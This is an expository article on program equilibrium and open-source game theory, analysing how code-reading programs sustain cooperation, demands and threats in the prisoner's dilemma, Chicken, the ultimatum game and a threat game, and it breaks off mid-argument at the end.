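# Threats, extortion and commitment among programs that read each other's code, in games other than the prisoner's dilemma

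## Programs that read each other's code, and what changes outside the prisoner's dilemma

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other player's program and then selects an action in an ordinary game, called the base game. Because that action can depend on the other program, a player can commit in advance to offers and demands, such as cooperating only with a program that cooperates back, or doing damage unless the other program complies. Game theorists study these games under the names "program equilibrium" and "open-source game theory", and use them to model software agents, contracts, and institutions whose rules outsiders can read.

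Most of the literature uses the prisoner's dilemma as its base game, where two entirely selfish players who meet only once can cooperate through programs that read each other's code. Many conflicts have other payoffs. Two sides may want different divisions of the same gain, or one side may be able to hurt the other. In those conflicts, players can use the power to commit in advance just as well for demands and threats.

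### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

A payoff matrix lists what each player receives for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. The payoffs here are the traditional 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

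A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Defecting therefore dominates cooperating, meaning it does better whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

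An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for the rest. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. It is still the only equilibrium, and neither player can reach the better outcome by changing only its own move.

### The program game

The owners write their programs and submit them at the same time. A computer runs each program with the other's text as input, and each program outputs an action. The owners then receive the base game's payoffs for that pair of actions. Submitting a program thus commits its owner to a rule for choosing the action, which the owner cannot later revise.

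*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the idea its standard form. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions, so no player gains by replacing only their own program. Every program has to halt, which Tennenholtz ensured by using a programming language without loops.

Programs that read each other's code avoid a problem that arises when people try to condition directly on each other's actions. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people planning a vacation. If each resolves to do what the other does, then both going and both staying fit their resolutions, and nothing selects between the two outcomes. If one resolves instead to do the opposite of what the other does, no outcome fits. In a program game, both programs are written before anyone acts, and each must produce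 an answer in finite time, so every pair of programs has a definite result.

The rules also allow programs that ignore their input and always play the same action. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which the players do not randomise is still an equilibrium of the program game. This is because an owner facing a program that ignores its input can do no better than a best reply to its fixed action. The result applies to every game below. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, even though programs add others.

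Duclaux and colleagues also consider what would happen if each player could always swap their program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. The program equilibria without randomisation would then produce exactly the equilibrium outcomes of the base game, and conditional programs (those whose action depends on the other program) would achieve nothing new. The results that follow depend on each player being able to see when the other's program has changed.

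### Two programs that cooperate

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both owners submit this copy-matching program, each gets 3. An owner who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching and the pair is a program equilibrium. The program needs its own text for the comparison. Either the rules supply it, or the program reproduces its own source code, a known trick that *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions in this context.

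Copy-matching is brittle because even a renamed variable makes two otherwise identical programs fail to match. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that people in different communities may write slightly different versions of the same program, which then defect against each other although both programmers meant to cooperate.

A more robust program checks what the other program does rather than how its code is written. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study one called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Given another program's code, DUPOC searches all strings of up to a fixed limit of k characters for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

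Nobody can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. Its owner therefore never gets the payoff of 0. DUPOC defects against a program that always defects, since no such proof exists, and both players get 1. If the other program always cooperates, there is a short proof, so DUPOC cooperates and both get 3.

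When two DUPOCs play each other, both cooperate if k is large enough. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, about 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect. The result follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which says, roughly, that if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the statement does have one. Duclaux and colleagues have since had a computer check the proof line by line. The pair is also an equilibrium, because if an owner replaces one DUPOC, the other cooperates only if it proves that the replacement will too, so the replacement earns 3 at best.

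One practical objection is that searching all strings takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. Two programs that both try the known proof of mutual cooperation first would finish almost at once. This helps most when the two programmers have agreed on much of their programs' design, so some of the old brittleness returns as a trade-off between speed and freedom of design.

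A program whose rule sounds friendlier than DUPOC's can still lead to mutual defection. The mirror image of DUPOC cooperates unless it proves that the other side will defect, but by the same theorem, two copies of it defect against each other.

### Where the idea came from

Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by committing irreversibly to a conditional choice, though Bastianello and Ismail note that he left it somewhat unclear whether the players move together or in turn. Howard's metagames of 1971 let one player at a time condition on the other's action, which stayed fixed. Programs entered the literature in the 1980s. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the copy-matching program in four separate works, by McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988, a different Howard), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and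 Wooldridge credit J. V. Howard's article with the concept of program equilibrium and Tennenholtz with formalising it. Tennenholtz started from von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

Conditional commitments are older than computers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, in which each party binds itself on condition that the other does, and shops that promise to match a competitor's price. Such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, which is efficient for the sellers but worse for their customers. More recently, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that read each other's code.

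### Three other games

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve.

| | Other dares | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Neither action dominates. If the other driver dares, it is best to swerve, which yields 1 instead of −9. If the other driver swerves, it is best to dare, which yields 5 instead of 3. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomisation, each with one driver daring and the other swerving, and each driver prefers the one in which they dare. In a third equilibrium, each driver dares with probability 1/6, earning 2⅔ on average, slightly less than the 3 from mutual swerving. They crash in one of every 36 encounters on average.

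In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split 12 units, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both players get 0. Once an offer is made, the responder does best by accepting any positive amount. A proposer who expects this offers as little as possible, which is 1 unit if units cannot be divided, and keeps the other 11.

The last game is the threat game, in which a threatener decides whether to harm a target and the target decides whether to pay. The threatener's payoff is listed first.

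| | Target does not pay | Target pays |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0, 0 | 4, −4 |
| Harm | −1, −10 | 3, −14 |

Payment moves 4 units from the target to the threatener. Harm lowers the target's payoff by 10 and the threatener's by 1, whether or not the target has paid.

### What the prisoner's dilemma makes easy

Both cooperative programs punish by defecting when they do not recognise a partner. In the prisoner's dilemma the punisher loses nothing by this, because defecting is the best reply to either move. An owner whose program defects against a defector gets 1 instead of the 0 from cooperating, so no owner would want to remove the punishment clause.

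In the other games, punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. The next table compares punishing with giving way when the other player has not done what the punisher wanted.

| Game | The punishing action | Effect on the punisher | Effect on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect against a defector | gains 1 | loses 4 |
| Chicken | Dare against a driver who dares | loses 10 | loses 14 |
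| Ultimatum | Reject an offer of 3 | loses 3 | loses 9 |
| Threat game | Harm a target who does not pay | loses 1 | loses 10 |

A program can still contain the clause, which does its owner no harm if the other side gives way, since it never runs. But the owner now depends on the other side giving way. A misunderstanding also does more harm in Chicken. When two differently worded copy-matching programs meet in the prisoner's dilemma, their owners get 1 each, the same as they would have had without conditional programs. Two Chicken programs that fall back on daring give their owners −9 each, far below what either driver gets in any equilibrium of the ordinary game.

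People who write programs for the prisoner's dilemma also have little to disagree about. Three of the four outcomes are Pareto-efficient, including 5, 0 and 0, 5, because any change from those two would leave the player with 5 worse off. But they give the other player 0, which is less than the 1 that always defecting guarantees, so no sensible owner would submit a program that settles for 0. If we ignore randomised mixtures of outcomes, the only efficient target left is 3, 3, which happens to treat the players equally.

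Chicken also has three efficient outcomes, and here the players could plausibly end up at the lopsided ones. A driver who swerves against a darer gets 1, the most anyone can get against a darer, so the other side has reason to accept a demand for 5. Mutual swerving and tossing a coin for who swerves both give each driver 3 on average, so both look fair, but each owner would rather have the 5. The problem is larger in the ultimatum game, because every split of the 12 units is efficient and one player's gain is always the other's loss.

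Several possible targets are awkward for proof-based programs. Critch and colleagues add a third action to the prisoner's dilemma, "encroachment", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection 1 and mutual encroachment 0. A natural program would look first for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroach if it found neither. Critch and colleagues left building such a program as an open problem, because the later search has to take account of the earlier one's failure. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is difficult because a proof that a search of a given length found nothing can itself be longer than the search allowed. DUPOC avoids this problem when it meets a copy of itself, because finding the proof it is looking for makes the proved statement true.

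Finally, the players in the prisoner's dilemma are interchangeable. Each has the same actions and the same payoffs, so "a program just like this one" fully describes a suitable partner. In other games, a proposer and a responder do different things, and a threatener can do harm while the target can only pay or not pay. Tennenholtz's general program handles this by listing an action for every role and looking up which player it is serving, so the programs can have identical text but act differently. He used it to prove a much broader result, that programs can sustain almost any division of the payoffs. A copy-matching program can therefore be written for players with different roles, but its text has to name a division. If two owners name different divisions, their programs don't match, and the mismatch triggers the punishment.

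### A gain for both, or a loss for one

Players can reach an efficient outcome in the threat game without clever programs. The threatener gets 1 more by refraining from harm, whatever the target does, and the target gets 4 more by not paying, whatever the threatener does. These dominant strategies give payoffs of 0, 0, and no other outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other.

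The threatener can submit a program that harms the target unless the target's program always pays. The target's owner then loses 4 by submitting a program that always pays and at least 10 by submitting any other, so paying is the best reply. The threatener gets 4, the highest payoff the game offers it, so it can't gain by switching programs. These two programs therefore form a program equilibrium, under the same definition that applies to cooperation between two copy-matching programs, and the harm never takes place.

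In the prisoner's dilemma, conditional programs can move the payoffs from 1, 1 to 3, 3, which benefits both owners. In the threat game, they can move the payoffs from 0, 0 to 4, −4, so the total is unchanged but the target loses 4 units to the threatener. If the target's program does not pay, the threatener's program carries out the threat. The two sides then lose a combined 11 units, and neither benefits.

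The value of transparency depends on the game's payoffs. The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues on undetectable substitutions implies that if neither side in the threat game could detect a change in the other's program, 0, 0 would be the only equilibrium outcome without randomisation. A target would prefer this opacity, but in a prisoner's dilemma each player could gain up to 2 units from transparency. Even with full transparency, the threatener is not guaranteed its 4 units, because a threatener program that never harms and a target program that never pays also form an equilibrium. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each owner expects the other to submit and what each can commit to.

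## How punishment clauses make almost any division an equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma and in the threat game, a program sustains an outcome by making every alternative worse for the other side. Tennenholtz proved that owners can use this method to sustain almost any outcome of any game as a program equilibrium, provided that the outcome gives each player at least their security level, which is the most a player can get when the other side acts to minimize that player's payoff.

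A driver's security level in Chicken, the payoff the driver can guarantee whatever the other driver does, is 1. Always swerving earns at least 1, even if the other driver randomises. The driver can't guarantee more, because the best reply to daring earns only 1.

A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players could produce it by some choice of actions, randomised or not. By the theorem, every feasible pair that gives each player at least their security level results from some program equilibrium. No other pair does, because a player getting less could switch to a program that ignores its input and plays safe, as a driver can by always swerving.

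Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because the original version, for repeated games, was widely known before anyone published it. In a repeated game, a player who breaks an agreement today can expect punishment tomorrow. Programs that read each other's code can punish a breach even in a game played once, because they can detect it in the code before anyone acts. Bastianello and Ismail prove a two-player version in which each player's strategy depends on the other's action instead of its code. They assume that both players get the worst payoff in the game if their strategies fail to settle on one outcome.

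### The construction

Tennenholtz's proof is a recipe for writing the programs. For two players it goes as follows.

1. Choose the payoffs to sustain, and note the action that each player must take to produce them.
2. For each player, find the punishing action, which is the one the other player would use to hold them to their security level.
3. Write a single text that contains both lists and a rule. If the other program's text is identical to this one, play the agreed action for your role. If it is not, play the punishing action.
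4. Have both owners submit that text.

When both owners submit this program, the texts match and the agreed outcome follows. If one owner submits a different program, the other owner's program finds a mismatch and plays the punishing action. The owner who switched then gets at most their security level, which is no more than they got from the agreed outcome. This holds for every replacement, because the punishing program reacts to the changed text and not to what the new program does.

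In the threat game, the threatener's security level is 0. If the target refuses to pay, the threatener's best reply is to do no harm, which earns 0. The target's security level is −10, since a target that faces certain harm does best by keeping its money. The outcome in which the target pays and the threatener does no harm gives 4 and −4, which is above both levels. This text sustains it:

```
If the other program's text is identical to this text:
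    as threatener:  do not harm
    as target:      pay
Otherwise:
    as threatener:  harm
    as target:      do not pay
```

The threatener's program spares a copy of itself and harms any other program. The target's program pays a copy of itself and no other program.

Neither owner gains by switching programs. As with the simpler threat earlier, the target's owner gets −4 by keeping this program and −10 or less by submitting any other. The threatener's owner gets 4 by keeping the current program and at most 0 by submitting any other, because switching loses the payment.

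A target can pay in equilibrium even though not paying is its dominant strategy. Dominance compares two actions while holding the other player's action fixed, but in the program game, an owner who switches their program from paying to refusing also changes what the other program does. The target's owner is therefore choosing between −4 for paying and −10 for refusing and being punished. The payoff of 0, for refusing without being punished, is not available.

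### The other games

The same recipe works in each of the running examples. The table lists the outcomes that qualify when nobody randomises.

| Game | Security levels | Punishing actions | Outcomes that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 and 1 | defect | (3, 3) and (1, 1) |
| Chicken | 1 and 1 | dare | (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) |
| Ultimatum | 0 and 0 | offer nothing; reject every offer | every split, and no deal |
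| Threat game | 0 and −10 | harm; do not pay | (0, 0) and (4, −4) |

In Chicken, every outcome except the crash qualifies. To sustain (5, 1), the text makes one driver dare and the other swerve. The driver who swerves gets exactly the security level and can't get more by submitting a different program, because the other program will still dare. To sustain (3, 3), the text makes both drivers swerve, and a driver who submits anything else faces a program that dares and gets at most 1.

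In an ultimatum game over 12 units, suppose both players submit the same program, which assigns 3 units to the proposer and 9 to the responder. As proposer, the program offers 9 to a matching program and nothing to any other. As responder, it accepts 9 from a matching program and rejects every offer from any other. A proposer who switches programs loses 3 units, and a responder who switches loses 9. The same argument works for any other division of the 12 units, so every split is an equilibrium.

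The theorem doesn't require the outcome to be efficient. Suppose that, under the text in the threat game, the target pays and the threatener still does harm with probability one half. The threatener then gets 3.5 on average and the target gets −9. This is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching programs. The target would get −10 or less. If the threatener switched to a program that never harms, it would save the cost of the harm but lose the payment and end up with 0.

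### Who may randomise, and when

The program in that last example outputs probabilities instead of a definite action. Tennenholtz allows this. Each owner submits one program, which may output a lottery over actions, and the two players' lotteries are independent. In *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), players may instead randomise when they choose which "commitment device" to submit. These devices play the same role as programs but always output a definite action.

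The change lets players coordinate their random choices. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two players who can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, each gets 0. The best fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who fights, which gives each player 5 on average. If the players randomize independently, they will sometimes both fight or both relinquish, and the highest equal payoff is 3⅛, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8.

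The devices of Kalai and colleagues let two players toss a joint coin without the trusted third party this normally requires. Each device contains a fallback action, a number between 0 and 1 that its owner draws at random, and a plan that sets the odds of every outcome. If the two plans are the same, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole part of the sum, and use the remaining fraction to select the outcome. If one player draws uniformly, the result is uniform whatever number the other submits, so neither can shift the odds alone. If the plans differ, each device plays its fallback action, which its owner has drawn from the strategy that holds the other player to their security level.

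The earlier timing creates a problem in games where a punisher has to be unpredictable because the other player could avoid any punishing action they saw coming. A program in Tennenholtz's model outputs only the odds of each action, so the other program can't read which one will be played. A device already contains the action its owner drew, which another device could read and respond to. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to design their devices so that none of them reacts to another's fallback action.

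The difference matters little in Chicken, because independent lotteries can reach every efficient payoff pair. If one driver always swerves and the other dares with some probability, their average payoffs can fall anywhere between (3, 3) and (1, 5), and swapping the roles covers the rest.

Kalai and colleagues also stress that commitment in their model is voluntary, since each player may decline to commit and play the original game instead. This option does not protect the target in the threat game. If the target declines to commit, its device does not match the threatener's plan, so the threatener's device carries out the harm.

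### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows which outcomes can be equilibria, but not which one to expect. Both (0, 0) and (4, −4) are equilibrium outcomes in the threat game, and every split is one in the ultimatum game. The working version of the Kalai paper, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, acknowledges that players need substantial coordination to achieve anything but mutual punishment.

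Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale in an office that stocks a huge number of contracts. The sale takes effect only if buyer and seller sign the same contract, and they will probably choose the same one if they can talk first. Talking helps less when the players expect different outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each driver in Chicken expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will see agreeing to toss a coin as an improvement.

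The working version suggests a default that players could adopt without spelling it out, such as the plan with the highest total payoff. This would settle the prisoner's dilemma but not the other three games, where several outcomes tie for the highest total. The efficient outcomes in Chicken all add up to 6, and the splits in the ultimatum game all add up to 12. In the threat game, the total is 0 whether or not the target pays, as long as no harm is done. Kalai and colleagues also mention restricting the available devices to those that produce efficient or fair outcomes. Someone would then have to decide what is fair and have the authority to impose it on both players.

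The theorem also takes no account of how much the punisher loses by punishing, because the punishment clause never runs when both owners submit the same text. If the threatener lost 1,000 units instead of 1 by harming the target, the security levels would still be 0 and −10, and (4, −4) would still be an equilibrium. But a threatener who saw even a 1% chance that the target's program would fail to match and refuse to pay would expect to lose about 6 units by submitting this program. The definition of equilibrium excludes that doubt, because it requires each program to be a best reply to the one the other owner actually submits. As DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) note in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, researchers have concentrated on the equilibria and not on what happens when players fail to coordinate on one.

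### When the texts differ

Such failures happen easily when programs must match exactly. In the threat game, two owners might agree on a payment of 4. If one of them types an extra space in their program, the target's program withholds the payment and the threatener's program does the harm, leaving the target with −10 and the threatener with −1.

Owners who can talk beforehand can agree on a program text, but this is much harder for people who write long programs independently and at different times. Looser checks on the text are easy to fool. Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, about an early tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. He believes the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

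Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does. They call these programs more robust, but Oesterheld told Filan that nobody has turned robustness into a formal solution concept like equilibrium. One obstacle is deciding how severely to punish a program that falls just short of full cooperation, such as one that cooperates 95% of the time.

### Programs that run each other

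DUPOC responds to the other program's behaviour by defecting unless it can prove that the other will cooperate. Proving things about the output of a large neural network may be impossible in practice. Running the network is much easier, so a program could simulate the other side. But two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish. Tennenholtz's loop-free language rules such programs out. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) instead allows general programs and reduces the payoffs according to how long the computation takes.

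Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) prevents endless simulation by adding a little randomness. In the prisoner's dilemma, his program cooperates with some small probability without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action. If the probability is 1/10 and two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after nine on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating the other, and each program above copies the one below it, so both players cooperate and get 3.

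An owner who switches to a program that always defects averages only 1.4, getting 5 the one time in ten that Oesterheld's program cooperates without looking at its opponent's code, and 1 the rest of the time. The wording of the opponent's code no longer matters, since Oesterheld's program treats any program that cooperates the same way. Oesterheld likens his program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. He also shows how to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for playing those games once.

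The design has two main limits. First, with three or more players, the number of simulations can grow without end, because a program that has to monitor two others starts 1.8 new simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.8 more. Second, the program gets only one action from each simulation, which makes it bad at enforcing an agreement to randomise.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* uses a trust game to illustrate the problem of policing randomisation. A sender can keep 3 dollars or send them, which doubles them to 6. The receiver then returns either 2 or 4 dollars. If the receiver returns each amount half the time, the sender gets 3 dollars on average, which is just enough to make sending worthwhile. From a single observation, the sender's program can't tell this receiver from one that always returns 2.

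In the same paper, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer propose a program that takes more earlier rounds into account. It first randomly draws the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If that number is zero, it plays an opening move. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including its own, once for each earlier round, and then responds to the whole history as a player in a repeated game would. It gives each simulated program a shortened list of random numbers, so that fewer rounds come before the simulated one. A simulated program has no information about whether more rounds will follow, so it can't behave well only when it is being simulated.

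The programs have to store the results of their simulations. If they reran a simulation every time they needed its result, their expected running time would be infinite when the probability of stopping is small.

### What simulation can sustain without shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues prove that if all the programs read the same list of random numbers, this design can sustain any feasible payoffs strictly above the security levels, including those that require a joint coin toss. This is nearly the full folk theorem. A program may still use private random numbers, but the others treat this as hiding its action and can punish it.

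The result fails without a shared list. Suppose two of these programs swerve against each other in Chicken, and each has a 10% chance of acting without running a simulation. One owner switches to a program that dares with probability 1%. The new program bases this choice on a random number that stays the same throughout the other program's simulations, so looking at more rounds reveals nothing more. The other program then detects a dare, and dares in response, with probability 0.9%.

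But the two programs draw their random numbers separately. When the other driver dares as punishment, the driver who switched is nearly always swerving and loses only 2. Daring against a driver who swerves gains 2, and it happens slightly more often. Even after allowing for the rare crash, the driver who switched averages about 3.0009 instead of 3. The gain shrinks as the chance of acting without a simulation shrinks, but any gain rules out an equilibrium. With a shared list of random numbers, the simulated dare and the real one would coincide, and the punished driver would lose 14.

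The outcomes (5, 1) and (1, 5) avoid this problem because they are equilibria of the ordinary game. A program that always dares, paired with one that always swerves, can sustain either outcome without simulating anything. The equal outcome in this version of Chicken does depend on well-timed punishment.

Cooper and colleagues give an example with a larger gap, in which three pirates share 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate, but one or two defectors can take 14 each. Any two pirates can also hire a lawyer who enforces 9 for everyone. No pirate's security level is above 9, so the folk theorem covers the equal split. But without shared randomness, one of the pirates can defect three-quarters of the time and average at least 10.65 pieces, whatever punishments the other two choose. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation-based programs in general, not only their own design,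 fall short of Tennenholtz's full theorem without shared randomness. It is still not known exactly which equilibria these programs can reach.

Timing matters much less in the threat game, because harm lowers the target's payoff by 10 whether or not the target is paying at that moment. Suppose the threatener's program does no harm with probability 1/10, and otherwise runs the target's program and does harm if that program does not pay. A target that always refuses loses 9 on average, while one that always pays loses 4, so paying is the best reply. Cooper and colleagues prove the general result for games like this one, in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Without shared randomness, their programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce by acting independently, as long as each player gets strictly more than their security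 level. The threatener's program therefore doesn't need to check for an exact match either, and it spares any target program that pays, however that program is written.

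## Chicken: programs that demand that the other side yield

The simplest demand program for Chicken ignores its input and always dares. An opponent that predicts this by reading the code and makes the best reply will swerve, so the opponent gets 1 and the demand program gets 5.

A program that always makes the best reply lets the other owner choose between two outcomes. It swerves if the other program dares and dares if the other program swerves, so the other owner gets 5 by submitting a program that dares and 1 by submitting one that swerves. The owners can't each get 3, because that requires both programs to swerve.

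Economists call this a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to an action, and a follower observes it and makes the best reply. In Chicken the leader gets 5 and the follower gets 1.

### Not responding, rather than moving first

In a well-known story about Chicken, one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, who then has to swerve. Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken* gives the usual explanation that a driver wins by turning a simultaneous game into a sequential one and committing to drive on.

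In a program game, the owners submit their programs at the same time, but a program that always dares still gets 5 against one that makes the best reply. It has the advantage because it dares whatever the other program does, and the other program chooses its action in response.

Changing the order in which the owners write their programs shows that timing isn't the cause. Suppose the owner of the best-replying program finishes and publishes it a year before the other owner starts work. That owner has moved first and still gets 1. If two owners each write a program that always dares, without seeing the other's work, they both get −9, whoever wrote first. (An owner who can show a finished program to someone who hasn't yet written theirs does gain from being early, but that is a race between owners and not between programs.)

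### Five programs against each other

The table below pairs five programs:

- **Always dare** and **always swerve** ignore their input.
- **The yielder** swerves if it proves that the other program dares. Otherwise it dares.
- **DUPOC**, carried over from the prisoner's dilemma, swerves if it proves that the other program swerves. Otherwise it dares.
- **The copy-matcher** swerves against a program with identical text and dares against any other.

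The proof system is sound, and the limits on proof length are high enough to allow easy proofs, such as that "always dare" dares. Programs of the same type are exact copies. Each cell lists the row owner's payoff first.

| | Always dare | Always swerve | Yielder | DUPOC | Copy-matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | −9, −9 | −9, −9 |
| Always swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
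| Yielder | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | −9, −9 | depends on the proof limits | 1, 5 |
| DUPOC | −9, −9 | 3, 3 | depends on the proof limits | 3, 3 | −9, −9 |
| Copy-matcher | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | −9, −9 | 3, 3 |

The yielder makes the best reply to both programs that ignore their input. It also swerves against the copy-matcher, because it can easily prove that their texts differ and that the copy-matcher will therefore dare.

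Four pairings in the table are program equilibria, even when owners may switch to programs outside the list. "Always dare" is in equilibrium with "always swerve" and with the yielder, and DUPOC and the copy-matcher are each in equilibrium with their own copy. The yielder and the copy-matcher are not in equilibrium with each other, because the yielder's owner could get 3 instead of 1 by submitting the copy-matcher's text.

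### Why two DUPOCs swerve

Two DUPOCs swerve in Chicken for the same reason that they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives the argument for FairBot, which is DUPOC without a limit on proof length. In Chicken, a proof that either program swerves would make the other swerve, so a proof that both swerve would make both swerve. By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement itself. So there is a proof that both programs swerve, and they swerve when they find it.

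To explain why the theorem holds, Critch and colleagues use a sentence that refers to itself: "If the programs verify this sentence, they will swerve." Suppose the programs verify it. They can also check that they have verified it, so they can derive that both will swerve, and this result makes them swerve. The sentence is therefore true. Since the programs can carry out this reasoning themselves, they can verify the sentence, and they swerve.

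*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves the bounded version of Löb's theorem, which DUPOC needs because its proof search is limited.

Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and that even some FairBots with different proof systems do.

### Why DUPOC is dangerous in Chicken

None of these proofs involves payoffs, so DUPOC behaves the same way in Chicken as in the prisoner's dilemma, and it never swerves against a program that dares. This rule protects its owner from the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma but leads to the worst payoff in Chicken when the other program is "always dare". DUPOC finds no proof that the other program swerves, so it dares and both owners get −9.

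DUPOC is therefore also a demand program, but it demands mutual swerving rather than the payoff of 5. An owner who expects to face DUPOC has no reason to submit "always dare", which would get −9 instead of the 3 available for swerving. But if someone submits "always dare" anyway, DUPOC's owner gets 10 less than they would have by giving way.

Critch and colleagues describe a conditional version of DUPOC that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. It cooperates with its copy and with DUPOC but never with a defector, so in Chicken it also crashes into "always dare".

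Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot as a refinement of FairBot, which gives up an easy gain by cooperating with programs that always cooperate. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. In Chicken, this means it swerves only if it can also prove that the other program would crash into "always dare". PrudentBot therefore dares against any program that would sensibly swerve to avoid that crash.

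### Two yielders crash

The yielder does well against simple programs but crashes when it plays its own copy. It swerves only if it finds a proof that the other program dares. The copy has the same text and the same input, so if one swerved, both would, and each would have proved something false. A sound proof system can't do that, so both yielders dare.

*Modal Chicken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defined the yielder under the name CarefulBot and wrongly claimed that the program swerves against itself. In the comments, one reader pointed out that the post's proof treats a true statement as if it were automatically provable, and another gave the soundness argument.

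Löb's theorem doesn't help here as it does with two DUPOCs, which swerve because they can prove that they will. If a yielder found a proof that its copy dares, the copy would find the same proof and swerve, making the proven statement false. Anyone who trusts the proof system can therefore conclude that the copy dares, but the yielder can't prove this within its limit. The statement that the copy dares is in effect equivalent to the statement that no proof of it fits within that limit, much like the sentence Gödel used to show that some truths of arithmetic are unprovable.

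### Changing what the program does when it finds no proof

Readers of *Modal Chicken* suggested a program that instead swerves by default and dares only if it proves that the other program swerves. It therefore never crashes, and it still gets 1 against "always dare" and 5 against "always swerve". Two copies both swerve, by the argument above with "dare" and "swerve" exchanged.

The cautious yielder even scores 5 against the original yielder. A proof that the cautious yielder dares would make the original yielder swerve, and a proof that the original yielder swerves would make the cautious yielder dare. This is the same kind of circle as with two DUPOCs. If the limits are large enough, Löb's theorem applies and both proofs exist.

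But two cautious yielders are not in equilibrium, since either owner could get 5 by switching to "always dare". If both switch, each gets −9. Owners who choose between these two programs face the payoffs of Chicken again, with "always dare" in place of daring and the cautious yielder in place of swerving. "Always dare" gets 2 more than the cautious yielder would against a cautious yielder, and 10 less against another "always dare". So it has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of meeting another "always dare" is below 1/6.

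The default also determines whether a program benefits from being able to prove more. Suppose one program uses Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses a stronger system that adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. A commenter on *Modal Chicken* argued that if both are cautious yielders, the one with the stronger system dares and the other swerves. If both are original yielders, the one with the stronger system swerves and gets only 1, while the other dares.

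The commenter wasn't sure of his proof, but the result holds if proofs can have any length. For two cautious yielders, the argument has two steps:

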